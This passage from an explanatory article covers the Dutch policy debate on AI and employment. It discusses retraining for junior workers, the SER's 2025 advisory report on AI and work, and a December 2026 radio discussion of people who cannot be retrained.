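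On the 2026 evidence, retraining and technology that complements workers deserve priority, especially for beginners, who normally learn by doing the simple tasks that AI now does. An employer that hires fewer juniors today may have no experienced staff to promote in ten years. The case for a robot dividend or wider shareholding would be much stronger if profits rose at the expense of wages for several years, which could happen even while unemployment stayed low.

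### The policy position since ChatGPT

The government has since put the question to the Social and Economic Council (SER), through which employers, unions and independent experts advise it. The government's request, *AI, de toekomst van werk en sociaaleconomische implicaties* ("AI, the future of work and socio-economic implications"), covered productivity, the quality of work, employment and income inequality. Its examples of people who could use AI included students, journalists, patent lawyers and doctors' assistants, a very different group from the fruit pickers and post sorters of 2014.

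The council's reply, SER's *AI en werk* (2025), was published that May. All the employers' and union organisations took part, and the text had broad support, although the members' parliament of FNV, the largest union federation, had yet to decide on it. This agreement has practical value because employers and unions negotiate much of Dutch training and working time in collective agreements, so they can act on some of these policies without waiting for a new law.

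The limits of retraining have since come back into the discussion. On 5 December 2026 Henk Volberda, a business professor at the University of Amsterdam, was a guest on the radio to explain how the Netherlands should introduce AI better to keep up internationally. The programme note, NPO Radio 1's *De toekomst van werken met AI* (2026), describes the country as a leader in using AI, whereas the complaint in 2015 was that it lagged behind in robots. It also warns that not everyone can be retrained enough, and raises the question of what those people should do. They need either an income that does not depend on keeping up with AI or an employer willing to build a job around what they can already do, because better training will not help them.
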